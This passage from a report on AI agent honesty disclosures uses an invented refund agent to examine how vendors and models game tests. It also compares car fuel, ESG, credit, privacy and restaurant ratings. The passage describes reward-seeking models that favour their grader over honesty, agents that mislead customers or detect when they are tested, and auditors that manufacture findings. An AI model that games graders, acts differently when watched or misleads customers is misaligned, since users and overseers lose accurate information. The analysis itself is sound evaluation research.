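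These experiments covered only programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Honest code could never pass, so a teammate's cheat both showed the other agents how to succeed and suggested that cheating was allowed. We therefore can't infer that refund agents would copy each other's lies. But the results do show that a profile of an agent working alone can be badly wrong about the same agent in a team, so a disclosure should specify whose work the agent can read.

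The invented refund agent might read such work even if it isn't part of a team. Suppose it looks up similar past cases before it replies, and in one of them an earlier agent kept quiet about the warranty, the customer gave up, and the system marked the case "resolved". To the refund agent, this would look much like an accepted cheat. The vendor can test whether such a case changes the agent's behaviour by running its 600 conversations twice, once with clean records and once with a case like this added, and publishing both rates.

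## Preventing developers and models from gaming the tests

*Gaming* means raising a score without improving the behaviour it is meant to measure. If retailers choose refund agents by their published honesty scores, a vendor may find it cheaper to win customers by raising only the score than by making its agent more honest. A model can also learn to game a test without its vendor knowing.

### How a score can rise while behaviour stays the same

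A vendor might train its agent on the published test conversations. The agent would then learn the right replies to those conversations but might still mislead customers with different problems. Testers can detect this by using new conversations of the same kind. If the agent misleads nobody in the 600 published conversations but misleads 3 in 100 customers in the new ones, it has mostly learned the replies to the published test.

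A vendor might also test one configuration and sell another. For example, it could test the refund agent with a system prompt that makes it check every warranty, then sell a faster version with a shorter prompt. The retailer can find out by running the published test on the agent it bought.

Some claims are too vague to disprove, such as a promise to help customers understand their options. A precise claim can still be too easy to meet, for example if the customer in every test conversation has already quoted the warranty. If every agent on the market passes, the test may be too easy, and a retailer can then try harder cases from its own records.

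A vendor that tests many versions and reports only the best result is harder to catch, because the published number comes from a real, properly run test.

### Why the best of ten scores is too high

Suppose that ten versions of an agent are equally good, and that each test has a standard error of 2 points. Any one version has about a 6.7% chance of scoring more than 3 points too high. The chance that none of the ten does so is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%, so half the time the best score is more than 3 points too high. The average excess is:

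expected excess of the best score = standard error × d(n)

Here d(n) is the average of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. For ten versions, the excess is 2 × 1.54, or about 3.1 points.

The distortion can be large when failures are rare. Suppose the vendor writes ten system prompts for the refund agent, and the agent misleads 1 in 100 of the customers whose claims would cost the retailer money, whichever prompt it uses. The vendor tests each version in 600 conversations. It should find about six misleading replies per version, but the version with the fewest will have only 2.6 on average. If the vendor publishes that result, the retailer will expect about 17 misled customers a month among its 4,000 difficult requests, but the real number will be 40.

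Choosing the best version is a normal part of developing a product, and if the versions really differ, some of the gain is real. But it is a mistake to publish the score used to make that choice. The vendor can avoid this by retesting the chosen version in 600 new conversations and publishing that result, whatever it is.

### Evidence from AI leaderboards

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gave the first systematic account of such practices. It examined Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The data covered 2 million of these contests and 243 models.

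Chatbot Arena let a few companies test versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs and suspect that only some developers knew private testing was possible.

To measure the advantage, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about ±21 points, so chance easily explains the gap. A company that could hide the lower score would have gained four places by luck. When the researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

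Nobody outside Meta knows how much it gained, because the scores of its private versions are not public. If all 27 had been equally good, with the same margin of error, the formula above suggests the highest score would have been about 21 points too high.

Developers that host their own models receive every prompt users send to those models, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data. The researchers also tested the effect of training on this data. A model trained on none of it won 23.5% of its contests on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts. When the data made up 70% of the training examples, the model won 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

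They also found that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one developers sold. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the site showed its model too rarely. They therefore have a motive to criticise the site, but that doesn't explain why one model received two different scores.

The leaderboard has since become a large business. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 the company behind it, now called Arena, had $100 million in annualised revenue from paid evaluations, and that every major lab used its rankings. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026).

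Arena has also added an alignment ranking, which covers whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report finishing a task. This is closer to a value disclosure than a popularity vote is. But Arena sells evaluations to some of the companies it ranks, so it has a financial reason not to upset them.

Votes can also mislead even when they are administered honestly. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that leaderboards based on users' preferences measure how persuasive an answer is to a typical user. A customer who is politely refused a refund and never told about the warranty might still give the refund agent a good rating.

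### Models that learn to please their grader

Developers train many models by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes two problems that can result. *Reward-hacking* means getting a high score through actions the developer did not intend. *Reward-seeking* means working out what would score well and doing it.

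A reward-seeking model can behave well. Suppose the refund agent mentions the warranty because it expects a grader to check for it. The customer gets the right answer, but the agent loses its reason to give it if it concludes that nobody is checking. An ordinary test can't distinguish this agent from an honest one, because both give the same replies.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell such models apart. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The measure is:

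gap = rate of promise-breaking when the grader favours finishing − rate when the grader favours honesty

If a model follows its developer's wishes, it should break its promise less often in the first condition, where the leadership prefers honesty, so the gap should be negative. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run. At an early stage, the model broke its promise 40% of the time in the first condition and 24% in the second, a gap of 16 points. At a late stage, the rates were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points.

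In 14 sets of programming tasks where the conflict was only about coding style, the model also sided with the grader more often as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, its choices changed much less. The training therefore seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in particular.

These results come from programming tasks and a training run without safety training, so they may not hold for a released model that answers customers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3, comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on how a developer trains its models.

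Gaming undermines a value disclosure when it occurs. A buyer who saw only that the late model broke its promises 9% of the time would think it kept them fairly well, but the same model broke them almost every time when it believed the grader wanted something else.

### Why varied training may make this worse

Developers usually correct a model's bad habit by training it on more kinds of situations, including ones where the habit fails. But the blog post *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

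Suppose a developer divides its training equally among 100 kinds of task. Checking warranties earns reward in only one, while working out what the grader wants may earn reward in all 100. If it does, and both habits start out equally common and equally effective where they apply, training will reinforce the second habit 100 times as often.

In the post's simple mathematical model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency can be offset by multiplying the variety by a roughly fixed amount, though real training may not follow this pattern. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training, and reports checks of it on several training set-ups. Such measurements could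 show whether arguments like this one hold for real models.

A trait can also spread when nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, a trait's frequency changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward, so the trait spreads if replies that have it tend to score above average. In a small simulation, a trait with no effect on the score became more common when it tended to accompany good answers and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. If the refund agent's evasive replies also tend to be short, and its vendor rewards short replies, training could make the agent more evasive without anyone intending it.

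### Whether training to the test is harmless

Arguably, training to the test does no harm if the test covers the behaviour people want. If a refund agent learns to be truthful in thousands of realistic warranty cases, its customers benefit, which is the purpose of training.

OpenAI trained a model by reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, and the model also improved on other tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models. GPT-OSS-20B improved in subject areas that the training had left out, and it better resisted prompts meant to give it a harmful persona. The results were much weaker for other models, perhaps because the training data was not good enough for them or they had less room to improve.

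A vendor can reasonably train an agent on the kinds of situations a test covers, but it needs to use different conversations from those in the test. A test contains a few hundred cases that represent thousands of others. Once the agent has trained on those cases, its score is no longer good evidence of how it behaves in the rest, even if the training did improve its behaviour.

Separate conversations don't solve reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which correctly anticipates its grader will score well in any situation the grader covers, so training on more situations won't penalise it. Even a test that covered every type of request would not show how the agent behaves when it thinks nobody is grading it.

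### Remedies and their costs

A hidden test prevents vendors from training on its conversations only until they see them. If the refund agent runs on the vendor's own servers, every test message passes through them, just as Arena's prompts pass through the developers' systems. A test organisation therefore has to replace its conversations regularly, perhaps every month.

New conversations are expensive, and they may be harder or easier than the old ones. The organisation can check by running one unchanged reference agent on both sets. A fairly bad agent is best, because one that misleads nobody can't score any better on an easier set. If the agent misleads 1 customer in 5, a test of 600 conversations measures that rate with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

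Registering a test in advance prevents a vendor from changing the rules after seeing the result. The vendor would record the version, the number of conversations, the act to be counted and the grader. This doesn't help if the vendor has already rehearsed with the same conversations, so somebody else should choose them. Registration also delays releases. If the registered rules contain a mistake, the vendor should publish the result under both the original and the corrected rules.

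Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards permanently publish every result, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, choosing the best of three equally good versions raises the expected score by about 1.7 points, compared with 3.1 for the best of ten. Publishing every result lets readers count the attempts and correct for them.

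Requiring vendors to publish the results of all their testing would give them a reason to look for fewer faults. It would be better to let them test privately as much as they like on their own conversations, and to require publication of every result from the official test.

Tests drawn from real use are harder to game. When the retailer checks a random sample of January's difficult conversations, the vendor can't have trained on them, and the agent can't know which ones reviewers will read. But the retailer gets the results only after some customers have been misled, and it needs permission to use the conversations. A reward-seeking agent might also behave well only because it expects such checks. The retailer could accept that as long as the checks continue and the reviewers can recognise a misleading reply.

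A vendor should not use the same grader to train its agent and to produce the figure it publishes, because the agent may learn to cheat in ways the grader misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) warns that this can happen when training penalises the cheating a monitor detects.

AI auditors can also game their own scores. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded an AI auditor for finding alarming behaviour, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings. It helped to have a judge compare pairs of investigations instead of scoring each one alone, and to include some models that had no hidden faults, which kept false alarms rare.

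Penalties for false claims make gaming less profitable, but they have to reflect the chance of getting caught:

penalty × probability of detection > profit from the false claim

Suppose the refund agent's vendor must pay a penalty if the retailer finds seven or more misleading replies in its sample of 600. If the true rate were 1%, twice the vendor's claimed limit, a sample would contain seven or more only about 39% of the time. To deter the false claim, the penalty would have to exceed about 2.5 times the vendor's profit from it. At a true rate of 4%, detection would be almost certain, so a much smaller penalty would be enough.

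Honest vendors would sometimes be penalized too, since an agent exactly at the limit would fail about 3% of such checks. Testing a second sample before imposing any penalty would protect most of them. Penalties also encourage vendors to make claims too vague to disprove, so penalties work only if the buyer or regulator decides what the claim must say.

### Secrecy and openness

A secret test is harder to train on, but outsiders can't check whether its conversations are realistic or its grader is fair. If the organisation that runs it also earns money from the vendors, outsiders have to trust it not to favour its clients. An open test is easier to check but also easier to train on. Developers could, for example, train on the transcripts that ImpactBench publishes.

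A test needs to be secret only while it is in use. The organisation can publish the definition of a misleading reply, the grading rules and a few sample conversations from the start. It keeps the current conversations secret for a month, then publishes them with every agent's replies and grades. Vendors can train on the old conversations because the next result will come from new ones. If the grading was unfair, anyone can show it once the conversations are published, and an independent assessor could inspect them before then.

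This arrangement suits a regulator, which needs the same test for every firm and can spread the cost of new conversations across the market. A single retailer has less need for openness because only it relies on the result. It can keep its test conversations private and show the vendor any failures when it complains about them. The vendor will then probably fix those particular failures, so the retailer should use different conversations for its next check.

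## What car, investment, privacy and restaurant ratings show

Cars, companies, apps and restaurants have been rated long enough for researchers to compare many of the ratings with what happened afterwards. The best record is for fuel use in European cars, because drivers and, more recently, onboard meters have measured the same quantity as the official test.

### Fuel figures for European cars

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, the model must undergo a laboratory test of its fuel use and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions. Buyers see the result in advertisements, some governments base car taxes on it, and regulators use it to decide whether the carmaker has met its emissions target. Transport & Environment (2016), a campaign group, reported that these tests often took place in carmakers' own laboratories. It also reported that the technical services that witnessed the tests earned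 fees for the work, and that enforcement was left entirely to national governments.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compares the official figures with emissions on the road:

gap = (real emissions − official emissions) ÷ official emissions

*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) puts the gap at 4% for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% for those registered in 2016. A car rated at 5 litres per 100 km would have used about 5.2 litres on the road if registered in 2001 and almost 6.9 if registered in 2016. These estimates use data from drivers who log their mileage and fuel on a German website, Spritmonitor.de. Earlier ICCT reports, such as *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), also used data from motoring clubs and car magazines. One of them put the gap at 8% in 2001 and 38% in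 2014, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's summary, *ICCT*. The gap grew several-fold in both series, though from different starting points.

An unrealistic test could explain a large gap, but not such a steady increase. The increase suggests that carmakers, who from 2009 had to meet CO2 targets based on the test, improved their test results much faster than they improved their cars.

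In 2017 the EU began to replace the test with a more realistic one, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). Since 2021, new cars with engines have had to carry a meter that records fuel use and distance travelled. *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) used the first data from these meters and concluded that the new test had roughly halved the gap. The gap was still 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesels, so drivers were using 1 to 1.5 litres per 100 km more than their cars' documents indicated.

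Those first data came from only 7% of the cars registered in 2021. Ford's German company and Mercedes-Benz supplied 43% of the sample, partly because few other carmakers collected data wirelessly. The sampled cars were also heavier than average. Díaz and colleagues later had data from 7.8 million cars and weighted them to match actual registrations. They found a gap of 18% for combustion cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. Drivers' reports on Spritmonitor.de gave only 11 to 12% for the same period, probably because the website has few company cars. Even a direct measurement in use can therefore mislead if the sample is unrepresentative. A vendor could make the same mistake by checking its refund agent only on the conversations that were easiest to collect.

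Díaz and colleagues also estimated how the gap affected climate policy. Between 2018 and 2023, official average emissions from new cars with engines fell by 16%, but real emissions fell by just 1%. The true improvement was probably larger, because the 2018 estimate relies on drivers' reports and the 2023 estimate on meters, which give higher readings. If both estimates had used the same source, the fall might have been about 6%.

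In the Commission's data, the average gap between official and on-road fuel use for petrol cars ranged from 10% at one manufacturer to 32% at another, so the official figures could mislead buyers comparing models. A car with an official figure of 6.0 litres and a 32% gap would look more economical than one with a figure of 6.6 litres and a 10% gap, but it would use 7.9 litres on the road while the other would use 7.3.

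### Plug-in hybrids and a postponed correction

The largest errors concern plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that owners can charge from the mains. Their official figure depends on the *utility factor*, the share of the distance that regulators expect owners to drive on electricity. In simplified form:

official emissions = utility factor × emissions on battery + (1 − utility factor) × emissions on engine

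A hypothetical hybrid emits nothing on its battery and 150 grams per km on its engine. If regulators assumed 80% electric driving, its official figure would be 30 grams per km. An owner who rarely charged it and drove only 20% of the distance on electricity would emit 120 grams per km, four times the official figure, even if the laboratory had measured both ways of driving perfectly.

In the ICCT's analysis, the gap between real and official emissions for plug-in hybrids grew from 265% for cars registered in 2021 to 401% for those registered in 2023. Real emissions from the 2023 cars were about five times the official figure. For 2024, Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* put the ratio at six. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* gives the underlying averages as 145 grams per km on the road and 24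 grams in the official figures. Real emissions had risen from 138 grams a year earlier, while official ones had fallen from 28.

The EU planned to correct the utility factor by lowering it in two steps, the second due on November 29, 2026. In March, European carmakers and suppliers sent the Commission's president a letter, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026). On November 28, the Commission postponed the second step until January 2030 for hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km. According to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026), the Commission said the delay would give carmakers time to invest in better hybrids and would reward longer electric ranges. EU governments or the European Parliament can still object.

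The EU had an observable quantity, a meter in every new car and millions of readings, but the official figure stayed wrong. Nothing required the correction to take effect once the measurements were in. A contract for the refund agent could avoid this by setting the consequence in advance, for example by automatically withdrawing the vendor's claim if the retailer's sample contains seven misleading replies.

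The hybrid's emissions figure would also have been more useful if buyers had received separate figures for driving on battery and on engine, which they could have weighted by their own charging habits. Similarly, the refund agent's vendor should publish the agent's rate among difficult requests as well as its rate among all requests.

### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Volkswagen installed software in diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA issued a notice of violation on September 18, 2015. A week later, Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, wrote that Volkswagen had admitted installing the software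 in nearly half a million cars.

This fraud shows why repeating a test can't expose a car, or an AI agent, that detects the test. The software would have produced the same low emissions in every laboratory. Measurements on the road revealed the higher emissions because the software had no test to detect there. The fraud concerned nitrogen oxides, which are air pollutants, so it does not explain the gap in fuel use.

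Besides a new test, the EU introduced compulsory checks on cars already in circulation, new enforcement powers for the Commission and a role for third-party testers, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s response to the “dieselgate” scandal* (2019). The auditors' press release, *EU vehicle emissions laws improved since Dieselgate, but challenges remain*, welcomes these changes but notes that they depend on national governments to carry them out. It also warns that carmakers may find ways around the new tests and that high costs may limit independent testing.

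American experience gives some support for independent checks. US testers have long measured vehicles on the road, and the ICCT's Uwe Tietge, quoted in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), linked this practice to the much smaller increase in the gap there. Tietge also considered the fuel figures that American buyers see very accurate on average, according to Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the testing, because US regulators also adjust the label figures to resemble ordinary driving, which would make them more accurate even without road tests.

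### Why investment ratings disagree

An ESG rating grades a company on environmental, social and governance matters, such as its emissions, its treatment of workers and the independence of its board. Investors usually pay for the ratings. Agencies often give the same company very different grades. In a 2019 working paper on five agencies, the correlation between their ratings averaged 0.61, according to MIT Sloan, where the researchers worked.

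Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, looked for the source of the disagreement among six agencies. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into a common set of categories and treated each rating as a weighted sum of category scores. Two ratings can then differ in three ways:

- *Scope*: one agency includes a subject, such as lobbying, that another leaves out.
- *Measurement*: both include a subject but measure it differently. One may look for a written safety policy and another may count accidents.
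- *Weight*: the agencies disagree about how important a subject is.

Suppose agency A rates a company only on labour and emissions, with equal weights. It gives 8 for labour, because the company has a good safety policy, and 6 for emissions, so the rating is 7. Agency B rates the same company on labour, emissions and lobbying, with weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. It gives only 4 for labour because it counts accidents. With 6 for emissions and 3 for lobbying, its rating is 4.6.

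If B measured labour as A does, its rating would rise by 1.6 points, to 6.2. Dropping lobbying as well would close the remaining gap of 0.8. In that order, measurement seems to explain two-thirds of the difference and scope one-third. But if B dropped lobbying first, its rating would rise by only 0.4, and changing the measurement would add 2.0. Because the effect of each change depends on whether the other has already been made, any such percentages depend partly on how the researcher separates the two causes.

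In the real ratings, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. Raters' different priorities explain very little of the disagreement, although people often suppose they are the cause. Even if all six agencies had agreed on what to include and how much it mattered, most of the disagreement would have remained.

Part of it came from what Berg and colleagues call a *rater effect*. An agency that thought well of a company overall tended to score it higher in individual categories. A person who has just read ten helpful replies from a refund agent may likewise be more forgiving of the eleventh. A tester can reduce this risk by hiding the vendor's name and giving each reader replies from several agents in random order.

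Nobody can measure how accurate an ESG rating is, because no single event would prove it wrong. Berg (2025), in a summary of *Aggregate Confusion*, expects ESG raters to keep disagreeing for this reason, and contrasts their ratings with credit ratings, which have one measurable outcome. Likewise, no single event would prove a refund agent's honesty score of 8 out of 10 wrong.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that ESG ratings still contain some real information, particularly about the relationship between ESG performance and stock returns. They oppose a standard rating because it would make an imperfect measure permanent, let companies manipulate it and discourage better ones. Berg does favour standardising what companies disclose about themselves.

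The EU's 2024 regulation on ESG raters takes a similar approach. Raters must get authorisation from the EU's securities regulator, publish information about their methods and manage conflicts of interest, but the regulation does not prescribe a method. It is too recent to show whether publishing methods will make ratings more accurate. Publication should at least help investors see that one rater counted policies while another counted accidents.

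A regulator could standardise the evidence about AI agents in the same way and leave the overall judgment to testers. Every vendor would use the same definition to report how many customers its agent misled, and each tester could decide how much that matters relative to speed or privacy. A standard definition could still lock in a poor measure, so the regulator would have to revise it when people found a kind of misleading reply that it missed.

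### Credit ratings and who pays

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Defaults are observable, and the main agencies usually agree closely. Yet before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest grade to many mortgage-backed securities that they soon had to downgrade sharply. Their agreement proved little about accuracy because they could all make the same mistake.

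The seller of a security chooses which agency rates it and pays for the rating. The seller can ask several agencies what grade they would give and hire the one that offers the highest, so an agency that stays strict may lose business. Even if every agency makes only honest errors, the published grade will tend to be too high, for the same reason that the highest score among ten equally good versions of an agent is too high.

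The official US inquiry into the crisis blamed flawed models, a drive for market share and weak public oversight, as well as the way agencies were paid. An agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake about house prices, but it would have had less to lose by admitting it.

If a vendor pays to have its refund agent tested, the retailer should ask who chose the tester and whether the vendor could have suppressed a bad result. A regulator or an industry fund could collect the fee from vendors and assign a tester at random. Vendors would still pay, but none could reward a lenient tester with more work. The tester would also need enough time and access to test the agent well, because an independent tester can still get the result wrong.

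### Privacy labels that developers fill in

Apple requires developers to declare what data their apps collect, how they use it and whether they link it to the user's identity. The App Store displays the answers as a short label, but Apple does not confirm each answer before it appears.

The claims on apps' privacy labels are precise enough to test. An auditor can install an app, enter invented personal details, record the data the phone sends and search it for those details. Researchers have done this and found apps that sent data their labels did not declare, including some whose developers said they collected nothing.

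Such audits can more easily prove a label false than true. An app may send data only after several weeks or only in some countries, and the auditor can't see what happens to the data on the developer's servers. Some false labels may be honest mistakes. A developer who builds an app with another company's advertising software may not know all the data that software sends, much as some vendors of AI products could not describe the training data of a model they had bought.

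The label has a definite subject and a short, readable form, and outsiders can easily check much of it. Its main weakness is that a false answer can reach buyers before anyone has checked it. Apple could run the traffic test itself on a random sample of new labels and hold back an update until the developer corrected any mistake. The equivalent for a refund agent would be to run a few hundred test conversations before the vendor's figure went into a public registry.

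### Restaurant grades and a disputed success

Restaurant hygiene grades are better designed, at least in theory. Public inspectors in Los Angeles County visit without warning and score each restaurant out of 100. Since 1998, restaurants have had to display the resulting letter grade in the window, where customers see it just before they choose.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose after Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants, and that customers became more responsive to hygiene. The Transparency Policy Project reports that restaurants with an A gained 5.7% in revenue, while those with a C lost 1%. Jin and Leslie also estimated that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. Many people then cited Los Angeles as proof that a simple label can improve health.

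Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) concluded in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that the evidence does not support the reported fall in admissions. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. The 2018 draft of the reanalysis extended the hospital data to 1983–2009 and added other records of illness. The expanded data showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades began.

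A hypothetical example shows how this could make grades look effective when they had no effect. Suppose Los Angeles normally has 100 admissions a month, an outbreak raises the number to 125, and it then returns to 100. Northern California stays at 100 throughout. If Los Angeles introduces grades as the outbreak ends, the grades would appear to have cut admissions by 20%. Neighbouring counties that had the same outbreak would show a similar fall without any new grades, and Ho and colleagues found that they did.

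In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their conclusion. They still find a clear decline compared with central and Northern California, but the decline is not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. The new rule could explain this difference if it also improved restaurants in neighbouring counties, for instance through chains that changed their practices everywhere. But the outbreak explains the difference at least as well, and the neighbouring counties are the better comparison because the outbreak affected them too. The health benefit is therefore unproven, though the grades may still have had a smaller effect.

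The share of the county's restaurants with an A rose from 58% when the scheme began to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Some kitchens probably became cleaner, but inspectors may also have become more lenient. Makofske (2020) points out in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption* that letter grades create a strong incentive to manipulate scores just below a threshold. If an A requires 90 points, an inspector can raise a restaurant with 89 from a B to an A by overlooking a one-point violation. The same point would hardly matter if the restaurant had to display its numerical score instead.

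Ho had earlier studied grading elsewhere and found that inspectors often scored inconsistently and that almost every restaurant in San Diego had an A. A grade that nearly every restaurant receives can't help a customer choose, even if it once encouraged restaurants to clean up.

This is a reason to publish the rate at which the refund agent misleads customers, with its margin of error, instead of a letter grade or a pass mark. If agents earned an A for misleading fewer than 1 customer in 200, a tester could change a grade by reclassifying one doubtful reply. A retailer that saw the rates on either side of the cutoff would notice how small the difference was.

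### What separates the better systems

| Rating | Observable quantity | Test before publication | Check in use | Result of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU fuel use | Yes | Often in carmakers' laboratories, with paid witnesses | Meters since 2021 | Correction for many plug-in hybrids delayed until 2030 |
| ESG | Not for the overall grade | By rating agencies | No agreed outcome to check | Clients may change agency |
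| Credit | Yes, default | By agencies that issuers choose and pay | Defaults, sometimes years later | Downgrades, lawsuits and tighter rules |
| App privacy | Yes, for data leaving the phone | None for most answers | Occasional outside audits | Developer may have to correct the label |
| Restaurants | Yes, for hygiene violations | By public inspectors | Unannounced visits | Lower grade in the window |

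At a minimum, a rating seems to need to measure something agreed and observable, because otherwise nobody can show that it is wrong. Credit ratings and privacy labels did this, but it was not enough to make them reliable. Independent testing removes one reason for leniency, but it doesn't make a test realistic. An independent laboratory using the old European fuel test would still have reported figures far from actual fuel consumption on the road.

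Checks on cars in use provided the most useful evidence, showing that the WLTP was better than its predecessor, that its advantage was slowly eroding, and that plug-in hybrids needed separate treatment. But a check only improves a label if somebody has to act on it, so penalties or automatic corrections matter. Los Angeles restaurants faced a consequence that customers could see within days, whereas carmakers have known for years that the official figures for their plug-in hybrids are wrong and have won more time.

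The restaurant dispute also raises the possibility that inspectors measure violations accurately and restaurants fix them without any measurable effect on illness, perhaps because many people catch food poisoning elsewhere. Similarly, better scores on a disclosure for refund agents would not establish that customers were better off. A regulator that introduced such a disclosure should therefore measure how many customers receive the refunds they are due, before and after the rule and in a comparable market without it.

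Five systems are too few to show how much each feature contributes, and they also differ in many other ways, including product complexity and the money at stake. The evidence is strongest for failures that researchers could observe, such as the wrong utility factor, and much weaker for a general formula that would make any label work.

### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

Regulators can usually assume that a car's test result will describe next year's production, because a model stays mostly the same for years, although Volkswagen's software and modern wireless updates show that a car's behaviour can change too. A retailer can't assume that a test of its refund agent will stay accurate, because the vendor can add "do not mention the warranty unless the customer asks" to the system prompt and mislead hundreds of customers within a week.

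The schedule of car regulation would also be too slow for the refund agent. The Commission published its first analysis of meter readings in March 2024, for cars registered in 2021. The ICCT's analysis of June 2026 only covered cars registered up to 2023. Those findings were still relevant because the cars were still on the road. After three years the refund agent would probably run on a different model, and the retailer needs its findings within weeks.

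Agents are much cheaper to test than cars. The European auditors worried that independent testers could not afford to test enough cars, but KnownLieBench costs about $12 per model, and a tester can run thousands of simulated conversations at once. Testers can also find the cause of a problem faster with agents. They can change one sentence of the system prompt, leave everything else alone and repeat the whole test the same day, while nobody could rebuild a car's engine that quickly.

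Repeating a test reduces only chance error. Running the old fuel test a thousand times on every European car registered in 2016 would have produced a very precise average, but real emissions would still have been about 37% higher. Cheap testing also makes it easier for a vendor to try many versions and publish the luckiest result.

A meter also measures fuel use, and carmakers must demonstrate its accuracy before they sell the car, but no instrument measures whether an agent has misled a customer. A vendor can log every conversation, whereas the ICCT had data for only 13% to 42% of each year's new combustion cars. A person or an AI grader still has to interpret the logs, and how hard this is depends on the claim. Checking a reply against a warranty record is fairly close to reading a meter, while judging whether an agent has good character is closer to awarding an ESG rating.

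The vendor also holds the logs. A carmaker collects much of the meter data too, but an owner can check a car's figure by comparing fuel receipts with the distance on the dashboard. A customer wrongly told that the warranty is invalid may never find out, so complaints will reveal only some of the failures. The retailer therefore needs its own access to the conversations and warranty records.

Responsibility is also harder to establish for AI agents. Somebody at Volkswagen had to design software that detected a test, and investigators could examine it. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and its developer may be unable to identify the part that does so. A law that punished only deliberate deception would miss such cases, but a contract that limited misleading replies in actual use would cover them, regardless of why the agent behaved better in the test.

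## Verifying a disclosure, scoring its forecasts and withdrawing it

A contract can limit how many customers the refund agent misleads, but only if someone other than the vendor can check the number. In the invented example, the vendor claims an average of at most 20 misleading statements per 50,000 requests for January 2027. Before relying on that figure, the retailer would want to know who ran the 600 test conversations behind it and whether the agent now answering customers is the one that was tested. In February, the retailer can compare the figure with what happened in January.

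### Three assurance levels

An *assurance level* is a grade that shows a buyer who tested a claim and how independent the tester was. Hsu and colleagues define three levels for their Agent Reliability Profile, the standard record of what a deployed agent may do and which controls contain it.

- **Level 1, asserted.** The institution that runs the agent compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings, and a named person signs it. Nobody tests the agent. A buyer learns what the institution believes it is running, much as an app's privacy label gives the developer's own account.
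- **Level 2, validated.** The institution tests the agent in its own environment and records the inputs and versions so that others can repeat the work. A buyer can conclude that no critical control failed under those conditions, but the institution chose the conditions and marked its own work.
- **Level 3, verified.** A qualified outside assessor runs the same tests and signs a separate report. A buyer then has much less reason to fear that the institution hid a bad result.

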